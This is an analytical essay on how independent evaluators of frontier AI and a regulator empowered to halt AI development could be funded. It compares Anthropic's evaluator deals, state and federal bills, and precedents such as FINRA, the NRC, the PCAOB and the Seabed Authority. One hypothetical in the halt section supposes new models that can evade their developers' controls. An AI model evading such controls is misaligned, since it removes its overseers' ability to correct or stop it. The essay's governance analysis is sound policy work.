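Frontier developers usually choose the outsiders who test their models, and often pay them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that a developer usually either agrees to an outside evaluation or commissions and pays for one. The developer controls the terms in both cases, and Kalkar and colleagues compare commissioned evaluations to the issuer-pays model at credit rating agencies. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they might gain from the better-funded system they want.

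In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the market in much the same way, though several of them also work for evaluators. Developers typically share confidential information with evaluators under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

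### An evaluator that takes no fees

The best-known exception is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

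AI companies do give METR free use of their models. METR's founder, writing online as elizabethbarnes, listed this among the reasons why METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". She also said that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses such donations, but it still needs access to the models. A developer that resented a report could make the next one much harder to write by restricting that access, even though it could not cut METR's budget.

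So far, METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey Anthropic cited was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its systems. This is reassuring, but a critical review of a report threatens a company much less than a finding that could delay a major release.

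Donors can also bias an evaluator. METR's donors probably worry about AI more than most people do, so any bias could make it too alarmed rather than too lenient. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a similar concern from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that many evaluators share social circles and ways of thinking with the developers' employees. A ban on industry money would not change those social ties or shared ways of thinking.

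### Anthropic hires Accenture

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access. Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic announced that its first partner would be the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, so Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year. That is almost three times what METR raised in its six months of fundraising, although some of the money will build capacity rather than pay for particular evaluations.

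Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The company thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR, by contrast, was negotiating to fund its own part of the work.

Accenture also has a business reason to want Anthropic's models to succeed. In December 2025 the two companies expanded a commercial partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Anthropic, 2025). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in the coming year. If Accenture's evaluators found a problem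 that delayed a new version of Claude, its consultants could lose business, even if Anthropic paid the evaluators in full.

AI evaluators that sell advice to the developers they examine are in a similar position to the Indian rating agencies that gave higher ratings to companies that bought their consulting. Kalkar and colleagues would prohibit evaluators from selling such advice. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

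On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture does not meet. They also said that no evaluator should accept a payment or other reward that depends on its findings, and nobody has reported that Accenture's fee depends on what it finds.

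Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, so $200 million from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its revenue, and it could survive losing the contract far more easily than a small nonprofit could. The loss might matter more to the managers at Faculty. The agreement is also non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Accenture plans to work with other developers. Working with them would make it less dependent on Anthropic but give it a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness, because they would also be choosing their evaluators.

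Anthropic later published its own requirements for evaluators, who should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic pays Accenture, so it is unclear how Accenture meets the second requirement, unless dependence means relying on Anthropic for a large share of its income. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a public agency with legal powers, while embedded evaluators are there because the company agreed to it.

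### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

An evaluator with secure funding is of limited use to the public if the developer can keep the evaluator's findings secret. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since the details of how a company trained a model may be commercially valuable as well as important for judging the model's risks. But a developer could also cite trade secrets to justify removing an embarrassing passage.

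Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations, a person familiar with them told Reuters. On October 15 the company announced the terms for METR, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

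Anthropic plans to offer evaluators three levels of access:

1. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to removals that they can publicly dispute.
3. At the highest level, they have access similar to an employee's, with about the same publication rights as at the middle level. METR is here.

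SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterward. SecureBio knows that Anthropic will make that decision after reading the review, so it has a reason to be agreeable, even if Anthropic pays it nothing and only wants to see whether it does careful work.

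### The public institutes

Taxpayers fund governments' own AI evaluators. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and gets its money from the department's appropriation. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The British AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. The EU's AI Office is a department of the European Commission and draws on the EU's general budget.

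These start-up figures are old and cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to what each institute spends today. But $10 million is a twentieth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in embedded evaluation in an average year. A public institute with that budget would struggle to hire the same people as the private evaluators or to check their work.

CAISI also shows the political risk of public funding. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and nobody gave a reason. According to Kahn, the centre was believed to have lost influence in a struggle between agencies over AI policy. The administration had already replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people with ties to a developer can protect an evaluator from industry influence, but it also makes the job harder to fill because the field has so few experts.

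The EU has charged the largest online platforms for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission collect a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no similar fee for developers of general-purpose models.

### What new laws say about money

Several American states have passed laws on outside evaluation, but these laws deal much more with who may evaluate AI than with who should pay. Kalkar and colleagues compare the laws and show who licenses or approves evaluators in each state. They do not identify any law that both takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer and pays the evaluator from a common fund.

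Illinois has the strictest requirement. From 2028, its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit of how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law does not name an authority to approve them. Developers will presumably hire and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits.

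If so, much will depend on what "financially independent" means. It might mean only that the auditor owns no shares in the developer and sells it nothing else. If it also ruled out a fee from the developer, somebody else would have to pay for the audit. An auditor whose only income was $5 million a year from each of four developers it audited could meet the first definition while depending on each client for a quarter of its income.

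Under California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, a state agency can approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. IVOs must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use an IVO, but those that want an evaluation can choose among the approved ones. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration will help the public find out who the auditors are, but companies can still hire the auditors who audit them.

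Connecticut is piloting a programme with up to five approved IVOs. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. Companies therefore have a reason to want a favourable verdict even if nobody believes it, much as investors once needed high bond ratings to satisfy regulators. The cap limits companies' choice of IVO, but with five available they could still shop around for a favourable verdict.

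New York's RAISE Act, the AI law that Alex Bores wrote, by contrast places a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long billed banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. The amended act appears to extend this practice to large AI developers, each of which would owe a share of the office's costs. This charge would be a levy, and a developer could not choose to pay a different office instead.

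Australia has not yet decided who will pay for oversight of frontier AI. On November 10, 2026, its government announced that it would create a regulator for frontier AI and require developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes significant penalties for companies that do not comply, but no arrangement for funding the regulator or paying the evaluators. The government has not published draft legislation. A levy would be familiar there, because Australia already charges financial companies much of the cost of regulating them.

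Nationally, the United States relies on a voluntary White House accord that technology executives signed in September. According to The National, the accord encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor and to appoint an independent committee to receive reports on their internal controls. Each company would find its own auditor.

### How FINRA works

Most proposals for a national AI body borrow from FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Almost every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it. A firm that dislikes FINRA's decisions can appeal or complain, but it can't switch to a more lenient regulator and stay in the same business.

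FINRA's members pay it a yearly levy that rises with their revenue, and other levies based on their trading and how many brokers they employ. FINRA also charges user fees for services such as registering brokers and reviewing certain share offerings. It keeps the fines it imposes, which should make it stricter if this affects its judgement at all, although its own policy limits how it may spend the money.

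FINRA must submit its rules and fee changes to the SEC, which can block them, and firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not make the final decision on whether a firm stays in business. An AI body on the same model might therefore need a government agency to review its decision before it could keep a developer out of the market.

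Complaints that FINRA is lenient have continued despite compulsory membership and SEC supervision. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them matter much to its budget. An AI regulator could not spread its funding so widely. If five frontier developers shared its cost equally, each would supply 20% of its income. A law could stop them from withholding the money, but a voluntary body would have no such protection.

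### The industry's plans

Demis Hassabis proposes a body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Hassabis has not set out a formula for dividing the cost or said who would approve the budget.

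Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research nonprofit, is worried about the voluntary stage. He understands the practical case for it, but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory. The timetable also matters for funding, because until the tests are mandatory, a developer could respond to a bad result by leaving and might withdraw its contribution.

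A few days after Hassabis published his plan, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the Trump administration was considering a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the standards. Banks need to protect themselves from AI-powered hacking, so they might press for stricter tests than the developers would choose. The plan did not make clear who would fund the regulator, and Trump had not yet reviewed it.

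The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a self-regulatory organization for the futures industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a similar one that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Kahn's description of the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organizations and supervise them is therefore too narrow. Congress could give an AI body a supervisor that knows more about technology than the SEC does.

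Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a body inspired by Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later reports that it would have no government oversight relied on unnamed sources. Stan writes that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

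The published accounts do not identify who would fund this authority, though its three founders are the obvious candidates. The accounts also do not describe any power to punish a company. SEC supervision and the legal duty to join FINRA stop a brokerage from escaping a strict decision. The new authority would copy FINRA's structure without that supervision or, as far as anyone has reported, a legal duty to join.

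Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a rival Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The three founders could choose tests that their own large safety teams can easily pass but a smaller company can't afford, which is the concern Stigler raised about incumbents and strict rules.

### Licensed evaluators under federal bills

Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers to the department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

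Baker Botts' summary does not say who would choose or pay the evaluators. Registration alone would not ensure their independence, because the SEC had officially recognised the largest rating agencies before 2008. Anthropic has said that it wants pooled or government funding in the long run, and it could easily show its commitment by writing that into its own bill.

The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require the largest frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Commerce Department would license the evaluators, and CAISI would develop standards for their work. Another draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license evaluators itself and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might help an honest evaluator publish a damaging report without fear of being sued by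 the developer, but it would also protect a careless evaluator from lawsuits by people harmed by a model it had approved.

The table compares the main plans with FINRA. "Unspecified" means that the published descriptions discussed above do not settle the point.

| Plan | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the examiner | Whether income depends on the verdict | What terms come with the money |
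|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for comparison | Member brokerages | FINRA, subject to SEC review | Nobody; brokerages must join | Not on leniency; it keeps the fines it imposes | Limits on how it spends fines |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Unspecified | One body; developers could decline at first | Unspecified; developers might leave while it is voluntary | Unspecified |
| Treasury-backed regulator | Unspecified | Unspecified | Apparently one body | Unspecified | Unspecified |
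| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unspecified; probably its founders | Unspecified | Unspecified; it would certify outside auditors | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unspecified | Unspecified | Commerce registers evaluators; who picks among them is unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Unspecified | Unspecified | Commerce licenses evaluators; who picks among them is unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

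The gaps in the last two rows could lead to very different systems. Suppose the Commerce Department licenses ten evaluators. If each developer can hire any of them and switch after a bad report, the evaluators will compete for perhaps five clients, who all want to pass. If the department assigns the evaluators and guarantees their fees, a strict evaluator loses nothing by reporting a problem. Congress could create either system without changing the tests, the licensing standards or the developers' legal duties.

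## What changes when the regulator can order a halt?

When the FDA refuses a drug, the rest of the industry keeps submitting applications and paying fees. An AI regulator with the power to order a pause could stop every frontier developer at once, including all the companies that fund it. Fees that cause little trouble when a regulator refuses one product may therefore work badly when the regulator has to stop a whole industry.

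### The halt cuts the authority's income

Suppose an authority costs $300 million a year to run and charges $10 million for each of 30 model reviews. It charges the same whether a model passes or fails, so it loses no income by refusing one. Then its staff find that several new models can evade their developers' controls, and it halts all training and releases for six months. If reviews are normally spread evenly through the year, 15 of them don't happen, and the authority loses $150 million, half its annual income.

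The authority would lose fee income during a halt, when it has the most monitoring to do. Its staff would have to check that nobody was training a model in secret, inspect data centres, and work out when developers could safely resume. The authority would spend less on testing, but it would still have to pay most of its staff.

Each additional month of the halt would cost the regulator another $25 million. A director who was unsure whether the danger had passed would have a financial reason to decide that it had. The prospect of losing that money could also discourage the director from ordering a halt at all.

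Some of the income might only be delayed, because developers could submit the 15 models after the halt. An authority with enough savings could wait for that money. But a developer might skip a version and submit one model instead of the two it had planned, and the authority would never collect the second fee.

A levy could have the same weakness, depending on how it is calculated. If it were charged on the computing power developers use for training, a halt to training would eliminate the revenue. If it were charged on their total sales, revenue would fall much less, because they could keep selling their existing models.

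### One refusal to pay matters

Suppose five developers each pay $60 million of the $300 million. If one withholds its share, the authority loses a fifth of its income. If the authority has already committed $240 million to salaries and computing contracts, it has nothing left for anything else that year. The other four could cover the gap by paying $75 million each, 25% more than before, but they would be funding the regulation of a rival that paid nothing.

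Washington Mutual paid at most 15% of the fees collected by its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, so each of these developers would matter more to the authority than that bank did to its supervisor. Even if the law required payment, a developer could pay late, challenge the bill in court, merge with another developer, or run out of money during a long halt.

### The budget is tiny compared with the stakes

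A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. That is about $178 million a day, so the authority's yearly budget would be less than two days' revenue for one of the companies it regulated.

A six-month halt would not necessarily cost Anthropic half a year's revenue. A halt to training need not stop the company from selling its existing models, and it would save some of the cost of training new ones. If the halt covered every developer, customers could not switch to a rival's newer model. The main cost would come from selling better models later, and it is hard to estimate.

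But even a small percentage loss would be large compared with the authority's budget. If the halt reduced Anthropic's revenue by 1% over six months, the company would lose $325 million. To end the halt, it could reasonably spend more on lawyers, lobbyists and technical experts than the authority spent on all its work in a year. The same figures show that developers could easily afford to fund a much larger authority.

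An order that covers models already on sale costs a developer more. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls a few days after their launch. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight and restored access about two weeks later. The Commerce Department does not depend on fees from Anthropic, so the order did not threaten the department's income, but that does not mean the order was right. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was and complained that the government had no rules or procedure for resolving it. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could now use such orders against any company that became "inconvenient".

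Developers might also want the regulator to be strict with their competitors. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an essay criticizing Hassabis's proposal, points out that a 30-day delay for one developer gives its competitors a head start. The essay argues that industry funding would give developers "a say in how much obstruction the regulator can sustain".

### What happens on day 31?

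Hassabis doesn't explain what would happen if the 30-day review in his plan ended without a verdict. While the system was voluntary, a developer could presumably release the model anyway. Once models had to pass before sale in the United States, an unfinished review ought to keep a model off the market, but the rules could allow its release.

Suppose the authority can finish three reviews a month and five developers submit models in the same month. If a missed deadline counts as approval, two models go on sale without a verdict. Developers can get this result without persuading or threatening any reviewer, just by keeping the authority short of staff, submitting at a busy time, or answering its questions slowly.

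If a missed deadline blocks release instead, the same shortage delays two models that may be safe. Developers would then have a reason to want a bigger budget for the authority, much as drug companies did when they agreed to fund more FDA reviewers. The default rule could therefore determine whether the industry lobbies for a larger or smaller regulator. The danger of blocking by default is that the authority could hold back a company's model indefinitely without justifying a refusal.

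The rules for a halt also need to specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. If the halt expires after 30 days unless the regulator finds new evidence, a regulator that can't afford the investigation will have to let training resume. If the halt lasts until the regulator lifts it, developers will lose more the longer the investigation takes.

### Nuclear reactors share the bill

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor or order one to shut down, and it gets most of its money from the companies it licenses. According to the agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the law requires it to recover about 100% of its budget from fees, excluding certain activities. For that year, its budget is $971.5 million, and it must collect $818.8 million, or 84%, from applicants and licence holders.

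About $188 million of that comes from service fees, which the commission usually charges at $337 an hour. The remaining $631 million comes from annual fees. Each of the country's 95 operating power reactors owes $5.554 million, while a permanently closed reactor owes $325,000.

When a reactor closes, the others have to cover its share of the fees. This year the number of reactors rose instead, from 94 to 95, because the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status. Without Palisades, by my arithmetic, each of the other reactors would have owed about $59,000 more, or roughly 1%. If an AI authority lost one of five equal payers, it would have to raise the others' bills by 25%.

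The annual fee depends on a reactor's licensing status, not on how much electricity it sells, so a reactor ordered to shut for six months should still owe it. The commission could therefore order a temporary halt without losing much income. But if half the reactors closed permanently and the cost of regulation didn't fall, the annual fee for the rest would double to about $11 million, which might drive more of them out of business. In practice, the commission would need fewer inspectors, so the fee would rise by less.

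The clearest recent pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set fixed deadlines for its final decisions and to enforce them by capping its service fees. The caps took effect in August 2026, and the commission plans to set the deadlines in a later rule. The commission's *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty and Lower Barriers* (2026) promotes the caps as making costs more predictable for companies.

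Once a review reaches its cap, the commission can't bill the applicant for more work. Another 10,000 hours at the usual rate would cost $3.37 million. Because the commission must recover nearly all of its budget, most of that cost would presumably move to existing licence holders' annual fees. Those licence holders would then have a reason to complain about a long review of somebody else's reactor, so the caps could put pressure on reviewers to finish early even if no applicant asked them to.

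Industry money did not protect the commission's staffing, either. The commission expected to have about 121 fewer full-time positions for direct regulatory work this year, mainly because staff had resigned under a programme the administration offered to federal employees. None of this shows that reactor owners have used their fees to obtain lenient safety decisions.

### A regulator waiting for an industry to begin

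The International Seabed Authority has to decide whether commercial mining beneath international waters should start at all. Created under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it controls mining in an area covering about half of the Earth's surface. It has issued exploration contracts, but nobody has yet mined there commercially. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, published by U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, reports that 20 countries sponsor exploration contracts and 40 have called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining.

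Contractors pay the International Seabed Authority a fixed annual charge for administering each exploration contract. The charge began at $47,000 in 2013 and rose to $60,000 and then $80,000, according to *Status of overhead charges for the administration and supervision of contracts* (International Seabed Authority, 2025). Each time, the Authority's finance committee recommended slightly less than the cost its staff had calculated. In 2025 the staff put the cost at $102,994 per contract, and the Authority approved a charge of $100,000 from January 2027 (International Seabed Authority, 2025).

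The International Seabed Authority (2026) expects these charges to raise $6.2 million in 2027 and 2028, about a fifth of the $30.7 million budget its finance committee has recommended for those years. Member states will pay nearly all the rest. The Authority does not immediately lose a contractor's exploration charge when it refuses permission to mine, but a contractor with no prospect of mining would have little reason to keep its contract.

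The larger conflict concerns future income. U4 notes that the Authority is supposed to fund itself eventually from mining revenue. If it never allows mining, it will have to keep asking governments for money. Those governments can also save money by approving mining, because the revenue would replace their contributions. The invented AI authority has a similar problem, except that the Authority would be giving up income it has never had.

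The International Seabed Authority also has to spend money on regulation before mining can produce any revenue. Its staff asked for $37.9 million for the next two years. According to its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee set aside one part of the request to consider separately and cut the rest by about 17%. The reduced budget is still larger than the current one, at $26.4 million. A pause authority would likewise need inspectors and equipment before it knew whether it would have to order a halt.

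By mid-June 2026, the Authority's members still owed about a third of that year's contributions, and 49 states were at least two years behind, long enough that they can lose their votes. But unpaid contributions from earlier years totaled only $573,000, because most of the states in arrears owe very little. With five large payers, a single missed payment could do far more damage.

### How easily can the Authority refuse?

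The Authority's voting rules favour approval. According to U4, the Authority's 36-member Council can reject a mining contract only with a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each of several groups of countries. One group consists of the four largest investors in seabed mining, so any two of them could block a rejection. In practice, the Council has always settled such matters by consensus.

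The Authority has also faced a deadline like the day-31 one. Under a 1994 agreement, a country that planned to sponsor mining could give the Council two years to finish its mining rules. Nauru did so in June 2021, and the rules are still unfinished. Some argued that after two years the Council would have to consider applications even without rules. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, reports that this remains highly contested and that the Authority has not approved any mining contract this way. Most states say mining can't go ahead without rules. The deadline did not force an approval, but the Authority and the companies have argued for years about what it meant.

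There is some evidence that the International Seabed Authority has been too close to mining companies. The Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) describes a promotional video for DeepGreen Metals, now The Metals Company, which was looking for investors. In the video, Michael Lodge, then the Authority's secretary-general, spoke of the need to mine the ocean floor. Former staff and scientists saw a conflict of interest. The Authority denied that its mandate contained any inherent conflict and said that member states, not Lodge's staff, decided the mining rules (Los Angeles Times, *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority*, 2022).

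Those member states also have conflicts of interest. U4 found that in 2025, nine countries that held or sponsored contracts also had representatives on all four bodies that oversee contractors and the Authority's finances. In 2022, the Council's president also headed a contractor. The Authority denies the specific allegations of misconduct against it. U4 did not assess them, but it found no sign of an independent investigation. Lily, Robb and Harrould-Kolieb's *Navigating private-sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* (2026) describes contractors' influence as "already significant" and opposes giving them the observer status that campaign groups have.

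Most of this influence seems to come from votes, official positions and personal contacts, not from the annual charge. A contractor that paid nothing could still benefit from having its sponsoring government on the Council.

A contractor can also look for another regulator. After waiting years for the Authority's rules, The Metals Company applied to the United States for permits covering many of the same areas. The United States has not joined the convention, and its legal right to issue such permits is disputed. The Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company was breaking its contracts, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Two of the company's subsidiaries then took the Authority to an international tribunal, claiming that the inquiry was unfair.

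Ocean News' *Tribunal Rules ISA Must Honor TMC Contractor Rights in Seabed Dispute* reports that the tribunal issued a provisional order telling the Authority to follow due process and give the subsidiaries enough information to respond. If each subsidiary holds one contract, their charges will total $200,000 a year, or 1.3% of the Authority's budget. The Authority can afford to lose that money, but it would lose much more if companies could mine without its permission.

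### Would companies pay for a halt willingly?

A developer that thinks AI is becoming dangerous may be afraid to halt alone. Suppose each of five developers would lose $5 billion by halting alone but only $1 billion if all five halted together. Suppose also that a common halt would spare each of them $3 billion in expected losses from a disaster, such as lawsuits and bans, but that one company's halt would barely reduce the danger. Each would be $2 billion better off with a common halt, yet none would want to go first. Paying $60 million a year for an authority that could halt all five would cost them far less than they stood to gain.

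Some developers seem to want common rules, which is a serious reply to the worry that they would use their money to prevent a halt. Axios reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all support a body that could limit access to systems it considered too dangerous. According to TechCentral, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within about a day. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the industry's own safety group.

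Praising a plan is much easier for a company than funding a body that can halt its work. Hassabis mentions a slowdown only briefly, as something the body could coordinate "if deemed necessary", and doesn't specify who would decide. The drug companies that agreed to fund the FDA are a weak precedent for AI companies funding such a body, because they were paying for faster decisions.

Developers may also change their minds when a halt becomes likely. In the example, each would gain even more if the other four halted and it kept going. So a developer might support a strong authority in general but seek an exemption for itself. The developer closest to releasing a better model would lose the most from a halt, while one that had fallen behind might welcome the chance to catch up.

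Companies' willingness to pay also depends on the halt covering nearly everyone. TechCentral points out that Hassabis has not explained how an American body would compel Chinese developers to take part. If they kept training, stopping would hurt American companies and leave much of the danger in place. An American developer that could move its training abroad would have the same choice as The Metals Company, and the authority could lose both the developer's payments and any power to halt its training.

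## How could an authority able to halt AI development be financed?

An authority that may have to halt AI development needs income that would continue despite a 12-month halt, a large payer's refusal to pay, and a legislature that wants to weaken the authority. No regulator has faced all three at once, so each precedent covers only part of the problem. The examples in this section use the same hypothetical authority as before, which has a budget of $300 million a year and regulates five frontier developers.

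### Public money for several years

Congress could fund the authority for five years with $1.5 billion from general taxation. A halt would not reduce this money, and developers could not withhold it. The best reason for using taxes is that the authority would owe nothing to the companies it might have to stop.

Congress can cancel money it has already approved. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported American public radio and television stations, used to receive its money two years in advance so that politicians could not easily punish it for a programme they disliked. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had approved for the next two years, which required only a simple majority in the Senate. Within weeks, the corporation announced that it would close.

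Paying the authority all five years' money at the start would protect it better, because Congress would then have to take the money back from the authority's own account. But an authority holding $1.5 billion could neglect its work for years before running short. A permanent claim on public money, like the CFPB's claim on the Federal Reserve, avoids repeated votes, but Congress still cut the limit on the CFPB's funding by almost half.

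### The levy that pays for audit oversight

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after auditors failed to stop frauds at Enron and other large companies. The board inspects and can punish the firms that audit public companies. Most of its money comes from a levy called the accounting support fee.

1. The board proposes a yearly budget and fee, which the SEC must approve.
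2. It subtracts what audit firms pay it in registration and annual fees.
3. It divides the rest among public companies and brokers. Companies pay according to their market value, and PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* puts the usual threshold for paying at $75 million.

The levy may not exceed the board's recoverable expenses, according to an SEC order published by Justia (2024). Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reports that the first bills went to more than 8,500 companies, and that the 1,000 largest owed 87% of the total. Those 1,000 owed less than 0.1% each on average, so the board would lose little if one refused to pay. A company that doesn't pay also breaks securities law, according to FindLaw's *SEC Publishes Proposed PCAOB Rules For Funding*, although it can ask the board to correct its bill.

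The levy has another advantage that an AI authority might not share. Public companies pay it, but the board inspects their auditors. A company may dislike strict audits because they cost more, but it is not itself being inspected. Developers paying for an authority that could halt their own work would have a much more direct interest in its decisions. The precedent better fits a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of AI companies.

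The levy did not protect the board from the SEC. In January 2026, the commission approved a budget of $362.1 million for the board, down 9.4% from the year before, and a levy of $306 million, down 18.4% (SEC, 2026). The board chairperson's pay fell by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the levy "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers".

Eight days later the SEC (2026) named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Logothetis had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms. The board has since proposed dropping a rule requiring the biggest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate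 and other offices*). The board's 2027 budget will be $350 million if the SEC approves it (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about an eighth less than in 2025.

Congress has threatened the board too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate.

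The SEC presents the cuts as careful use of money that companies must pay. It is too early to know whether audits have become worse, and it is unclear whether the companies that pay the levy lobbied for the cuts. The compulsory levy determined who would fund the PCAOB, but the SEC could still decide how much the board spent and who ran it.

### How a formula can fail in court

The European Commission divides its yearly supervision fee among the largest online platforms mainly by number of users. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting those bills, ruling that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a more formal rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

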